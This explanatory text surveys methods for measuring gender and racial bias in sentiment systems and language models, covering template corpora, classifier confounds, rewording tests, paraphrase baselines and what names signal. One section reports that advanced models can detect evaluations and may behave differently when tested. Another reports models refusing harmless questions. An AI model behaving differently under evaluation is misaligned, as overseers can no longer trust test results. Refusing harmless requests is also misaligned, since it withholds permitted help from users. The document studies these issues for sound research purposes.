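*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, calls tests like these classifier-based metrics. Their results can be wrong because the classifier can fail a template test too. Suppose a language model writes the same things about sons and daughters, but the classifier scores any sentence with "daughter" 0.04 higher. The test will show a difference of 0.04 and wrongly attribute it to the language model. If the model's text about daughters is actually 0.04 less positive, the two effects will cancel out and the test will show no difference.

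Zhang and colleagues tested several scoring tools on the EEC sentences. The sentiment model showed the modest differences of 0.03 to 0.04 reported earlier. The regard classifier showed differences of about 0.02 for both gender and race, and a widely used toxicity classifier showed no reliable difference. A measure of how masculine or feminine a text's wording is responded most strongly, but it is designed to detect gendered words.

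The danger is greater when the test compares occupations. Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi's BERT model, for example, scored sentences about scientists far higher than the same sentences about truck drivers. A tester who used that model as the classifier could find a large bias in continuations that differed only in the job named.

Huang and colleagues anticipated this problem and used three classifiers. One was Google's commercial sentiment tool, and another was a BERT model that labelled 92.7% of a standard set of test sentences correctly. The third only counted opinion words. If a text has *p* positive and *n* negative opinion words, its score is

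$$\frac{p}{p+n},$$

or 0.5 if it has none. The word counter was only 69.6% accurate, but it has no entries for names, countries or jobs and so cannot react to them. The three classifiers gave distances of different sizes, but all three showed smaller distances after the extra training. This is good evidence that the training changed the text itself, especially since the second method had relied on labels from Google's tool and might have suited that tool in particular.

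The researchers also asked people to rate 100 generated sentences. The human ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the BERT model's scores, 0.75 with those from Google's tool and 0.67 with the word counter's. People also rated 50 continuations each of a prefix about a designer and one about an accountant. The distance between the two sets of human ratings was 0.333 for the original model and 0.056 after training with the second method. For Libya and Iceland, it fell from 0.291 to 0.155. With so few sentences and only three possible ratings (negative, neutral or positive), chance would produce a distance of roughly 0.07. After training, the ratings therefore showed no clear difference between the designer and the accountant, but they still showed one between the countries.

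Human raters aren't perfectly neutral either. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (Herbert, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1976 psychology experiment in which people watched the same reactions from a baby. They tended to call the reactions anger if they believed the baby was a boy and fear if they believed it was a girl. Sheng and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the group from their raters, and a tester can hide it from a classifier in the same way. A tester can also swap the identity terms in the finished text and score it again to see how much of the difference comes from the classifier.

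### How the choice of tool and settings affects the result

Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, compared results from different set-ups. They divided the average score of text about women by the average score of text about men, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. For GPT-2's continuations of the *BOLD* prompts, the sentiment ratio was 1.03 with VADER, slightly in favor of women, and 0.94 with a neural classifier, slightly in favor of men.

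Those ratios are close to 1. There is also some doubt about the neural classifier, because the paper says that it was trained for sentiment on SQuAD, a question-answering data set. Some differences in toxicity were larger. In one comparison of text by GPT-3, one classifier rated the text about women as 83% more toxic on average than the text about men, while another rated it as 15% less toxic. With different prompts, both classifiers rated the text about women as more toxic.

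The toxicity ratio also rose from 1.07 to 1.43 when GPT-2 wrote 50 tokens after each *BOLD* prompt instead of 10. Changing how randomly the model picked its words could reverse the direction of the difference. Some of the toxic passages didn't insult the person in the prompt. For example, one sentence that began with "the ladies" went on to call a man a fool. Akyürek and colleagues recommend reporting results for several prompt sets, classifiers and settings, and having people check a sample of the text.

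### Asking a model what a man or a woman would feel

A test doesn't need a second classifier if the model outputs the emotion label itself. *Angry Men, Sad Women* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024) used 7,586 event descriptions from an international survey in which people reported situations that had made them feel one of seven emotions. One description is "When I had a serious argument with a dear person". The researchers told a model to take on the persona of a man or a woman and asked for the main emotion it would feel during the event.

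They tested GPT-4, a small Mistral model and three sizes of Llama 2, each with three wordings for the persona. This produced 227,580 answers (7,586 × 2 × 3 × 5), of which 212,936 remained after they removed those longer than one word. The table shows how often the five models together gave some of the most common emotions.

| Emotion | As a man | As a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 |
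| Frustration | 9,419 | 5,990 |
| Pride | 3,275 | 1,392 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 |
| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 |
| Joy | 4,415 | 6,520 |

These differences are far larger than those most EEC tests find. The gap was widest in the largest Llama 2 model, which answered "anger" 3,270 times as a man and 645 times as a woman. The Mistral model had the smallest differences, but most were still statistically significant. When the models answered "anger" as a man, they also answered "anger" as a woman in 53% of cases. In the rest, they often switched to sadness, fear or hurt.

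Because the survey recorded what people felt, the researchers could check whether the answers were correct, which is impossible with the EEC. They checked the middle-sized Llama 2 model and limited its answers to the survey's seven emotions. The model overused anger in the role of a man and sadness in the role of a woman. As a man, it recognized 93% of the events that had made people angry, but only 51% of its "anger" answers were correct. As a woman, it recognized 49% of these events, and 81% of its "anger" answers were correct. For events that had made people sad, it recognized 98% as a woman and 88% as a man, but only 46% of its "sadness" answers were correct as a woman, compared with 85% as a man. The survey can't show how often men and women feel each emotion in daily life, because it asked for examples of all seven and collected nearly the same number of each.

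The instructions probably explain part of the effect. The models were told in one of the three to answer "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity", and in another that it was critical to stay true to the role's characteristics. Such wording could reasonably be read as a request to make gender matter. The results show that these models draw on stereotypes when asked to play a man or a woman, but not that they would score "My son feels devastated" and "My daughter feels devastated" differently. The finding is relevant to role-playing chatbots and simulated survey respondents.

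Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025), in *From Anger to Joy*, gave the same survey to GPT-4o mini and small models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, using personas from 110 countries. Gemma 2 answered "anger" as an American and "sadness" as a Zambian when asked about the aftermath of a big fight with one's parents. Overall, the models gave "shame" more often for countries in Asia and the Pacific, and "fear" and "joy" more often for African countries. The models' answers differed notably from those of survey respondents from those countries, especially for negative emotions.

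### Mentioning gender without asking for a role

Herbert and colleagues came closer to the original template test by having models judge someone else's feelings. They took 1,000 software-written captions for photographs of people, each describing who is in the picture, where they are and what they are doing. They made a second version of each caption by swapping gendered words, such as "man" with "woman" and "he" with "she". They then gave six models a list of 26 emotions and asked them to choose those the person was probably feeling. The models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.3, TinyLlama, a DeepSeek chat model and a newer version of the small Mistral model from the persona study.

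For each model and emotion, the researchers used a chi-square test to check whether the emotion appeared more often for one gender. GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek and TinyLlama had no significant differences, GPT-4o mini and Mistral had one each, and Llama had two. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o mini, Mistral and Llama are each biased for at least one emotion, but their results don't support this. Of the 155 tests they could run, about eight should have fallen below the 0.05 threshold by chance, and only four did. None of the four would remain significant after the correction that Kiritchenko and Mohammad used.

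These results don't prove that the models ignore gender. The chi-square test compares only totals, so, like a signed mean, it misses changes that cancel out. It also treats the two versions of a caption as unrelated, which makes real differences harder to detect. And with 1,000 captions, the rarer emotions may not have appeared often enough to reveal even a fairly large gap. Still, nothing in these results resembles the pattern of angry men and sad women. The closest comparison between the two studies is Mistral, which had significant differences for most emotions when it played a role, but for only one of 26 when the gender was a detail in a caption.

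Herbert and colleagues also tried to make Mistral less biased. Adding "Disregard any gender bias you have" to the prompt left one significant difference. Showing the model two examples in which a man and a woman got the same emotions raised the number to five, which is more than chance would readily explain. Training the model on 100 captions, each in a male and a female version with the same emotions, left none. They present training as the effective remedy, but the untrained model had only one significant difference to remove.

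### Messages written for different audiences

*Who Gets Which Message?* (Tunazzina Islam, 2026) also studied generated text, but used messages addressed to a group instead of sentences about one. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large wrote 50-word messages encouraging people to support either fossil fuels or clean energy. The prompt gave the reader's gender and age group, and in the main experiment also a theme and a region of the United States. This produced 440 messages per model, or 1,320 in total.

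A classifier that recognizes 27 emotions scored the messages on two of the clean-energy themes. On the theme of future generations, Llama's messages to women averaged 0.31 for caring, compared with 0.15 for its messages to men. GPT-4o's messages to men scored higher for approval than its messages to women (0.39 compared with 0.31). The study used two other themes to compare age groups. Llama's messages about the economy scored higher for optimism when written to young adults than to people over 65 (0.27 compared with 0.17) and lower for caring (0.26 compared with 0.41).

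Each of these gender comparisons uses only 20 messages to women and 20 to men. If the study tested every emotion, plus a neutral category, for both themes and all three models, it ran 168 gender tests, and about eight would be significant by chance. It reports 25 significant differences, so some are probably real. But several are tiny, such as 0.002 compared with 0.001 for sadness. The messages also often address readers as "men" or "sisters", and those words may affect the emotion classifier's output.

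Islam also measured how forceful the messages were, using an index that adds three parts:

$$\text{PBI} = \frac{H-L}{H+L} + \frac{C-G}{C+G} + 0.1\,I.$$

*H* and *L* are the numbers of verbs that present someone as active and passive, *C* and *G* are the numbers of confident words like "will" and hedging words like "might", and *I* is the number of commands. Messages to men scored higher than messages to women with GPT-4o (0.56 compared with 0.33) and Llama (0.12 compared with −0.01), but the difference for Mistral was not significant. The second part, confidence, was significantly higher in messages to men for all three models. The first part is probably less reliable, because the published examples seem to count the nouns "waves" and "storms" as active verbs.

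The index barely correlated with VADER's sentiment scores (at most 0.13 in either direction), so a test of sentiment alone would have missed most of this difference. But the prompt specified whom to persuade, and a writer might reasonably address different readers differently. Islam did not measure whether the messages persuaded anyone.

### Refusals and prompt wording

A conventional sentiment system always returns a score, but a language model may decline to answer. In the study of nationalities, Llama 3.2 refused 5.98% of questions for countries in Asia and the Pacific and 3.34% for those in Latin America. When answering as a North Korean, it sometimes refused questions about even harmless events, such as getting into a crowded bus. GPT-4o mini never refused, and the other two models almost never did.

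If the tester drops refusals, the remaining answers for two countries no longer cover the same events, so a difference between them may come from the events rather than the countries. In the gender study, removing answers of more than one word, including refusals, took out about 6% of the data. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues noticed that refusals occurred particularly with the female persona. Testers can avoid the problem by comparing only events that the model answered for both groups and reporting each group's refusal rate separately.

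Language models also need a prompt, and its wording can change the result. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) put nine tests of social bias into a common format. Some assess each group separately, and others have the model choose between groups or between stereotyped answers. This difference systematically changed how biased a model appeared. The tests cover social bias in general, but the finding is a reason not to compare a study that scores each sentence separately with one that shows a model both sentences and asks which person is angrier.

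### Could a model know the test?

The EEC sentences and the papers about them have been online for years, so many language models have probably been trained on them. The EEC has no correct scores to memorize, but a model could learn from the papers that the two sentences in a pair should get the same score. The emotion survey comes with answers, and a model that had memorized them would tend to give the same emotion for both genders, making the measured bias smaller. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem with their own two models by keeping the templates out of the training data. In the other studies, the models' developers had chosen the training data. There is no direct evidence of how much exposure to bias tests changes the results.

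A model might also detect that it is being tested, even if it has never seen the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most advanced models can often distinguish evaluations from normal use. If they behave differently when evaluated, the results don't show how they behave in normal use. This ability is difficult to measure because a prompt that detects it well in one model can do little better than chance with another, and the ranking of models can depend on which model produced the examples of normal use.

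Their benchmark doesn't single out bias tests, so whether recognizing a test affects a model's sentiment scores is unknown. A request to rate "My son feels devastated" from 0 to 1, with no context, looks much more like a test than a customer's complaint does. Researchers could put the same pairs into realistic tasks, such as sorting customer messages, and see whether the score differences change. The strongest current models would be a sensible place to start. The newest model in the studies of emotion and generated text described here is GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025, and even the 2026 audit of targeted messages used models from 2024.

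## Do the results survive a rewording of the templates?

A tester uses "The situation makes my son feel angry" to represent the many things people might write about angry sons. If rewording it as "My son is feeling angry due to the situation" changes the verdict on the system, the test has partly measured the wording. A system may also react as strongly to any other change of word as to the change from "son" to "daughter", a problem left open earlier.

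### Forty rewordings of seven templates

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded the seven EEC templates that contain emotion words. They wrote 40 new versions by hand, changing the tense, switching between active and passive, or using synonyms. The edits ranged from replacing the full stop with an exclamation mark to restructuring the sentence, so that "I made [person] feel [emotion word]" became "[person] is [emotion word] because of me". A small group of language-processing experts reviewed the new versions and voted on which to keep.

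The researchers trained one model, RoBERTa-base, on the valence tweets from the 2018 competition. For each template, they used a paired t-test to compare the model's predicted probability of positive sentiment for male and female sentences. With the original wording, male sentences scored significantly higher in six of the seven templates, and the seventh showed no significant difference. The last three columns of the table show how many rewordings gave each result.

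| Template | Original verdict | Male higher | Female higher | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [person] feels … | Male higher | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| [person] found himself/herself in … | Male higher | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| [person] made me feel … | Male higher | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| [person] told us all about … | Male higher | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| The conversation with [person] was … | Male higher | 3 | 0 | 3 |
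| The situation makes [person] feel … | Male higher | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| I made [person] feel … | No significant difference | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Thirteen of the 40 rewordings changed the original conclusion. Nine removed a significant difference, three produced one, and one reversed the direction of the difference.

A tester who relied on a single template would therefore have had about a one-in-three chance of reaching a different verdict after rewording it. A tester who pooled all the rewordings, as Kiritchenko and Mohammad pooled their templates, would probably have reached the same conclusion as one who pooled the original seven, because male sentences scored significantly higher in 28 of the 40 rewordings and female sentences in only one. Zhang and colleagues' description of the EEC as highly sensitive to minor rewordings thus fits its individual templates better than the corpus as a whole.

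Some of the 13 changed verdicts may also reflect only small changes in the scores. A p-value that moves from 0.04 to 0.06 changes the verdict, though the score difference may hardly have changed, and the published results for sentiment list verdicts without the sizes of the differences. Some edits also removed a gender cue from the test sentences. The "himself/herself" template had the most changed verdicts, four out of seven. Four of the rewordings listed for it, such as "[person] is managing a/an [emotion word] situation", drop the reflexive pronoun, which is one of the two words that signal gender, so a weaker gender difference would be expected.

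The choice of system seems to have mattered more than the wording. This model favored male sentences, but most of the 2018 valence submissions with a significant difference favored female ones. So did the RoBERTa-based model that Zhang and colleagues ran on the same corpus.

### Tests with fewer templates

Seshadri and colleagues found much larger changes in tests that use a single template. One such test has a model fill in the blank in "[blank] is [trait]" and measures the share of traits it associates more with male words than with female ones. For positive traits, the share was 22% with the original wording and averaged 53% over four rewordings. It was 67% with "was" instead of "is", and 6% with "can be described as". In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, changing the template from active to passive changed the gender difference from −0.114 to +0.175. The results of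 a toxicity test with five templates changed less, although its measure of unequal missed detections still more than doubled.

Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, asked whether such edits also change which of several models looks least biased. One of their two tests, Winogender, uses sentences with two people and a pronoun, such as one in which an engineer tells a client that "he" must pay on time in future. The model must identify whom "he" refers to, and the bias score is the share of sentences in which its answer changes when "he" becomes "she". The researchers added an irrelevant clause after the occupation ("The engineer, who just returned from the beach, informed …"). This raised the score for the large version of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 15.4% to 23.5%, but lowered the score for the medium version from 16.7% to 14.8%. The large version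 therefore looks slightly less biased than the medium one on the original sentences but much more biased on the longer ones.

Their other test, BiasNLI, gives a model pairs such as "The doctor bought a bagel" and "The man bought a bagel". Neither sentence implies or contradicts the other, and the score is the share of pairs for which the model recognizes this, so a higher score means less bias. When the researchers put "did not buy" in both sentences, one model's score dropped from 41.6% to 13.4% while another's rose from 15.3% to 20.0%, which reversed their order. (The paper describes the drop as a reduction in bias, but by its own definition it is an increase.)

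Selvam and colleagues point out that a count of changed answers measures gender bias only if the model otherwise interprets the sentences almost perfectly. A model that makes mistakes about who did what may change its answer for reasons unrelated to gender.

### Every swap is a compound treatment

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue that this weakness affects every counterfactual pair. The tester wants to measure the effect of gender but can only replace words, and the new words differ from the old ones in more than gender. They may be rarer, or the system may split them into different tokens. The tester could also have signalled gender with a different pronoun, name or explicit statement, and each might have changed the output by a different amount.

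In causal inference terms, the swap is a compound treatment, because it combines the variable of interest with the wording that carries it. Gender then has no single effect on the score unless all the possible wordings have the same effect. In sentiment classification, for example, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) suspect in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* that models misread sentences with the word "White" as negative partly because writers seldom state that someone is white.

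Yang and colleagues estimate how much of the effect could come simply from editing the text. They make a second edit that keeps both the meaning and the group, as a baseline similar to a placebo in a drug trial, and test whether swapping the group changes the output more. Another approach would be to signal gender in many ways and check that the results agree.

### Gender swaps and paraphrases in medical questions

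The tasks in their study include medical diagnosis, triage and guessing a person's occupation, but none is sentiment analysis. We therefore can't infer from the results how sentiment systems behave, though the same method can be used to test them.

The first experiment used 919 multiple-choice questions about diagnosis, chosen so that the patient's gender should not affect the answer. In one copy of each question, the researchers swapped every gendered word. In another, they had GPT-5.2 paraphrase one sentence while changing the same share of tokens as the swap. They then counted how often each edit changed the answers of two DeepSeek-R1 models.

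| Model size | Answers changed by gender swap | Answers changed by paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.272 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 |

Swapping the patient's gender changed about one in seven of the smaller model's diagnoses, but this was not detectably more than a paraphrase changed. The swap changed 7.4% of the larger model's diagnoses, 1.4 percentage points more than a paraphrase did. Without the last two columns, a tester might attribute all of these changes to gender.

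The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the gender swap, because heavier paraphrases change more answers. In a separate check with a Llama model and a triage question, paraphrases that altered 5% of the tokens changed 6% of the answers, and paraphrases that altered 60% changed 14%. Comparing a one-word swap with a complete rewrite would therefore hide real effects of gender. In one patient's message, the swap changed one token out of 58, and the matching paraphrase replaced "a somewhat intense ache" with "a fairly intense ache". The researchers gave GPT-5.2 up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of the target. If it failed, they generally used the closest attempt that didn't exceed the target, so the baseline is, if anything, too small.

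The statistical test works on one prompt at a time. Let $p_i$ be the original prompt, $p_i'$ the version with the group swapped and $p_i''$ the paraphrase, and let $d$ measure how far apart the model's outputs for two prompts are. For each prompt, the excess effect of the swap is

$$D_i = d(p_i,p_i') - d(p_i,p_i'').$$

A one-sided paired t-test then checks whether the average $D_i$ is above zero. For $d$, Yang and colleagues recommend a measure that compares the probabilities the model gives to each answer, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Such a measure detects a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, which a count of changed answers would miss.

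They applied this test to an earlier study, MedPerturb, which had concluded that a patient's gender and style of writing influence language models more than they influence doctors. The reanalysis used 100 patient descriptions, three yes-or-no questions about treatment and two Llama models. The four kinds of edit were swapping the gender, removing it, adding uncertain language and adding colorful language. With five measures, this made 120 tests, and only 5 showed a significantly larger effect than the paraphrases. All 5 involved colorful language and the smaller model, and none involved a gender edit.

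The method can detect large effects. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", 87% of the smaller model's answers changed and 96% of the larger one's. But a hundred descriptions are too few to detect a small effect, and on one question the smaller model answered "yes" 99% of the time before any edit, which leaves little room for answers to change. Yang and colleagues therefore say that the effects of gender are indistinguishable from those of paraphrasing, not that gender has no effect.

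A simpler control is to run the same prompt several times. *FairPair* (Dwivedi-Yu, Dwivedi and Schick, 2024) did this for generated text. It changed "John" to "Jane" in passages that a model had written about John, compared these with the model's passages about Jane, and checked whether the differences exceeded the usual variation between passages from the same prompt. Yang and colleagues tried a similar check on the triage questions. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit had a larger effect than rerunning the prompt, but only 2 of those 14 effects were significant when compared with the effects of paraphrasing. The two checks use different statistics, so the change of baseline may not explain all of that drop. Rerunning does not help with a conventional sentiment system, because the same sentence always gets the same score.

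### Small effects in a consistent direction

Comparing only the sizes of score changes ignores their direction. If swapping the demographic term nearly always raises the score, while paraphrases raise it as often as they lower it, the swap has a systematic effect even when both change the score by the same amount.

Yang and colleagues found such an effect in Bias-in-Bios, a set of short biographies. They had two Qwen3 models decide whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to reduce its probability from 50% to about 38% if a model had considered the two jobs equally likely. But the models were nearly certain about most biographies, so the shift seldom changed the answer. In the main sample of 4,472 biographies, the swap changed the larger model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often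 than paraphrasing did. A tester who looked only at changed answers could easily conclude that the model was unbiased, despite overwhelming evidence of a shift in one direction.

The same point weakens another of their results. They reanalyzed the test described earlier, in which language models make decisions about people. For the larger Llama model, changing the person from white to Black raised the log-odds of a "yes" by an average of 1.00 over 70 scenarios. Yet none of the 14 changes of gender, race or age had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase of the same length. But the researchers tested only how far the outputs moved, so the result doesn't rule out a consistent preference. A change of race might push most decisions the same way, while paraphrases push some towards "yes" and others towards "no". A test that kept the direction of each change would be more informative.

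A consistent direction isn't conclusive either. A harmless edit can also shift the average, so a signed difference needs a baseline just as an absolute one does. Yang and colleagues found such shifts when they repeated a study of whether GPT-2 would deny pain treatment to patients of different races and genders. Of 28 comparisons between groups, 5 were significant after correction for the number of tests. But paraphrasing the descriptions also changed the average probability of denial significantly in 18 of 28 comparisons, and adding the sentence "This patient record has been reviewed" changed it significantly for all eight groups.

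### Adding the control to an EEC pair

To apply the control to the EEC, a tester needs a second version of each sentence frame that differs by about as much as the swap does. In "The conversation with my son was heartbreaking", the swap changes one word, and so does replacing "conversation" with "discussion". Scoring both versions for both people gives four numbers. Suppose a sadness system returns these (invented) scores:

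| Wording | Son | Daughter | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation with my [son/daughter] was heartbreaking. | 0.70 | 0.74 | +0.04 |
| The discussion with my [son/daughter] was heartbreaking. | 0.65 | 0.69 | +0.04 |

The swap changes the score by the same amount in both wordings, so the result for this frame holds after rewording. The new wording lowers both scores by 0.05, which is more than the swap changes them.

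Write $\Delta_i$ for the score difference in frame $i$ and $R_i$ for the change from rewording the son's sentence. The test of size then uses

$$D_i = |\Delta_i| - |R_i|,$$

which is 0.04 − 0.05 = −0.01 here. If the average of $D_i$ over many frames is clearly above zero, the system reacts more strongly to the change of person than to an ordinary edit. To test direction, the tester compares the average of $\Delta_i$ with the average of $R_i$, and repeats this with several kinds of rewording, since "discussion" could have a systematic effect of its own. A swap that raises the average score by 0.04 is noteworthy if a dozen harmless edits each shift the average by less than 0.01. It is unremarkable if several of them shift it by 0.05.

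The two invented systems compared earlier show why both tests are useful. System B changed its scores by 0.175 on average when "son" became "daughter", but in both directions. If one-word rewordings also move its scores by about 0.17, B is unstable in general. If they move its scores by only 0.03, B reacts to gender in particular, though without favoring either one. System A's differences averaged only 0.02 and all pointed the same way. Ordinary rewordings could easily have a larger effect, so the test of size might miss a real bias in A that the test of direction detects.

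The EEC's lists of names also provide a baseline. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that triage emergency patients, includes swaps between names from the same group, such as "Keisha" to "Aaliyah". An EEC tester can likewise compare the change in score when "Amanda" is replaced by "Adam" with the change when "Amanda" is replaced by "Heather", without writing any new sentences. If the second change is usually as large as the first, the system is probably reacting to individual names, and any gender effect must be sought in the averages over all the names. This baseline uses the same type of edit as the gender test, unlike replacing a word elsewhere in the sentence with a synonym.

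Good rewordings are hard to find for the shortest templates. "My son feels devastated" has four words, so even a one-word edit changes a quarter of it. Replacing "feels" with "is" seems safe, but replacing "devastated" with "crushed" might change how sad the sentence is, and a good system should then change its score. Such a rewording makes the threshold for detecting bias too high, so the test may miss a real bias. Automatic checks don't settle whether a rewording keeps the meaning. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) used placebo edits on several sets of texts, including Amazon reviews, and had two language models judge them. One accepted 88% to 97% of the edits, depending on the data, and the other only 44% to 72%. The EEC has just 144 frames, so people could check every rewording.

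### Averaging over many wordings

Another response to unreliable templates is to use more of them, so that the quirks of each wording tend to cancel out. Selvam and colleagues saw a similar benefit with words when they rebuilt BiasNLI many times from random selections of its 164 occupations. The scores varied less when the selections were larger.

Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, tested the effect of rewording on eight language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models had to agree or disagree with 200 stereotypes, so this task too differs from sentiment analysis. When the researchers asked the same question in five equivalent ways, the answer changed at least once for 17.1% of the combinations of model and stereotype. Some of these changes were random, since 6.3% of the answers changed when the researchers sent an identical prompt three times, compared with 10.5%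 when they used three wordings. A model's overall bias score varied by 5 to 14 percentage points between wordings, but the ranking of the models stayed mostly the same.

Gan and colleagues then compared ways to sample 200 answers per model. When all 200 came from one template, the bias score differed from the mean over all 360 templates by 10.6 points on average. When templates and stereotypes were picked at random, the error was 1.9 points. The templates also varied the task, the model's assigned role and the tone, so the improvement doesn't come from wording alone. The error was measured against the average of the researchers' own templates, which may not resemble the ways people use these models.

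For the EEC, this suggests spreading the sentences over more templates. The corpus uses each of its seven emotional templates 1,200 times. With the same number of sentences, a tester could use 70 templates 120 times each and learn much more about whether a difference holds for other phrasings.

Some of the instability reported for language models comes from how researchers score the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on general benchmarks and traced much of the variation to rigid scoring, which rejected correct answers that were phrased differently. Rigid scoring could also affect a sentiment test in which a language model replies in words. It can't explain the 13 changed verdicts on the EEC, because that model produced a probability directly.

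Reasoning before answering may also make results more stable. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* put its questions in 54 wordings and found that bias scores varied less when models reasoned step by step, so testers needed fewer wordings for a reliable estimate. But reasoning also strengthened the models' preferences when they had to choose between two groups, so a stable result can still be biased.

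A model trained to pass a published test might look fair only with the published wording, and rewording the test can help detect this. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) checked for this in two commercial models that rated places on qualities such as the intelligence of their inhabitants. Neither model showed less bias with the original wording than with the new wordings. The biggest change was in how often one of them, GPT-6 Luna, declined to answer. Its refusals to rate intelligence rose from 10% to 61% when the researchers reversed the rating scale.

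More templates can average out the effects of template words such as "conversation" or "feels", but "daughter" appears in all of them. If something about that word other than gender affects a system's scores, adding templates won't remove the effect.

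## Does swapping a name or a word change only the demographic group?

Any word that signals a group carries other information too. "Latoya" and "Heather" differ in the race that most Americans would guess, how common they are, what family background they suggest and how a language model splits them into pieces. Averaging over twenty names reduces the effect of any single name's peculiarities but doesn't remove differences between the lists as a whole. If the African American names in the EEC are rarer on average, or suggest poorer people, the race test measures those differences along with race.

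### What people read into a name

The race test works only if the names signal race. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, checked this for names used in audit studies. In an online survey, 7,881 people in the United States each saw 20 first names from a pool of 200 and typed the race or ethnicity they associated with each. The names came from New York birth records, which also give the mothers' race and education. When respondents saw no last name, as in the EEC, they recognized the Black names as Black 75% of the time and the white names as white 87% of the time.

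Nine of the EEC's twenty African American names were in the pool, and some signal race more reliably than others. In the birth records, 84% of children named Latoya had Black mothers, compared with 61% of those named Leroy and 33% of those named Jasmine. When the first names were paired with a typically Black last name, more than 95% of respondents thought Tanisha was Black, but fewer than 65% thought Jasmine was. The EEC's race comparison gives all these names equal weight.

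Choosing only the clearest names would create another problem, because unmistakably Black names tend to come from less educated families. Respondents recognized 92% of the Black names favored by the least educated mothers, but only 60% of those favored by the most educated. Even names with similar racial associations can differ in class. About 92% of boys named DaQuan had Black mothers, as did about 92% of those named Jabari, but 13% of the DaQuans' mothers had been to college, compared with 57% of the Jabaris'.

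People infer social class as well as race from names. In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) ran five surveys with 11,530 respondents in total. Respondents guessed that people with Black names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with white names. One survey also told respondents what degree each person had. When both groups had a bachelor's degree from a state school, respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower class. The gap was much smaller, but still present, when both groups had a degree from an Ivy League university.

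These surveys asked people to think about class, which an employer reading a résumé may not do. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers in their experiment inferred class from the names. A sentiment system may have learned the same associations as the survey respondents or different ones, which a tester could check by putting DaQuan and Jabari into the EEC templates. If the two names' scores differed about as much as those of typical Black and white names, race could not explain that difference, and class would be a plausible explanation.

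Names also suggest an age. Of the names on the EEC's lists, "Nancy" and "Roger" bring to mind older people than "Katie" and "Josh". Díaz and colleagues found that some sentiment tools react to the words "old" and "young", so these tools might also react to old-fashioned names. The regression by Dayanik and colleagues accounted for this, but the 2018 t-tests did not.

### Rare names, split names and famous names

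Many language models encode a common name as a single token but split a rare one into several. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, examined 5,748 first names from US voter files and found that white names and men's names were the most likely to be single tokens. Both names in their title are in the EEC. "Nancy" is one token for BERT but two, "N" and "ancy", for RoBERTa and GPT-2, so the difference in token count between two names can depend on the model.

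The researchers sorted 686 names by race, gender and length to separate the effect of length from the other two. They then gave a BERT model multiple-choice questions about everyday situations in which the name should make no difference. For each name, they measured how often wrong answers containing a particular word misled the model. With "Nichelle" in the question, for example, wrong answers containing "violent" misled it 183 times out of 5,457. They repeated this for 736 words, which gave each name a profile of 736 rates.

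An and Rudinger then tested whether the profiles showed which group a name belonged to. For each pair of groups, they averaged three randomly chosen profiles from each group and assigned every name to the group with the nearer average. If the model treated both groups alike, about half of these assignments would be correct. Every assignment was correct for Black and white women's names that were all single tokens, so the model treated names differently by race even when gender and length were held constant. Length had an effect too, since the model treated Black women's one-token names differently from their three-token names.

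Perfect sorting shows that a difference is consistent, but the difference may still be small, since small regular differences across 736 numbers can be enough. The results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were weaker. The experiment didn't fully separate length from rarity, because rare names tend to have more tokens. It tested reasoning about social situations rather than sentiment, but sentiment systems built on the same networks receive the names in the same form.

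The cause affects the choice of remedy. An and Rudinger retrained BERT on questions in which names of every group and length appeared equally often, and the model still treated them differently. They conclude that the differences come mainly from pretraining. If so, adding more tweets about people named Latoya to a sentiment system's training data may not help much. They also point out that explaining the differences by tokenization wouldn't make them fair. A system could score sentences about Nichelle lower because her name splits into more tokens, and she would still be at a disadvantage.

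A name can also be associated with a famous person. An and Rudinger give the example that a system should answer differently when asked when Adam Smith and Bessie Smith were born. The EEC weakens such associations by using only first names, but "Harry" may still be associated with a prince and a fictional wizard. Some of the names are also ordinary words. "Ebony" is a wood, "Jasmine" is a flower and "Frank" means candid. A word-count system that ignores capital letters can't distinguish the name "Frank" from the adjective. Removing one name at a time and recalculating the average would show whether a result depends on a few names like these.

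### Names and the people who bear them

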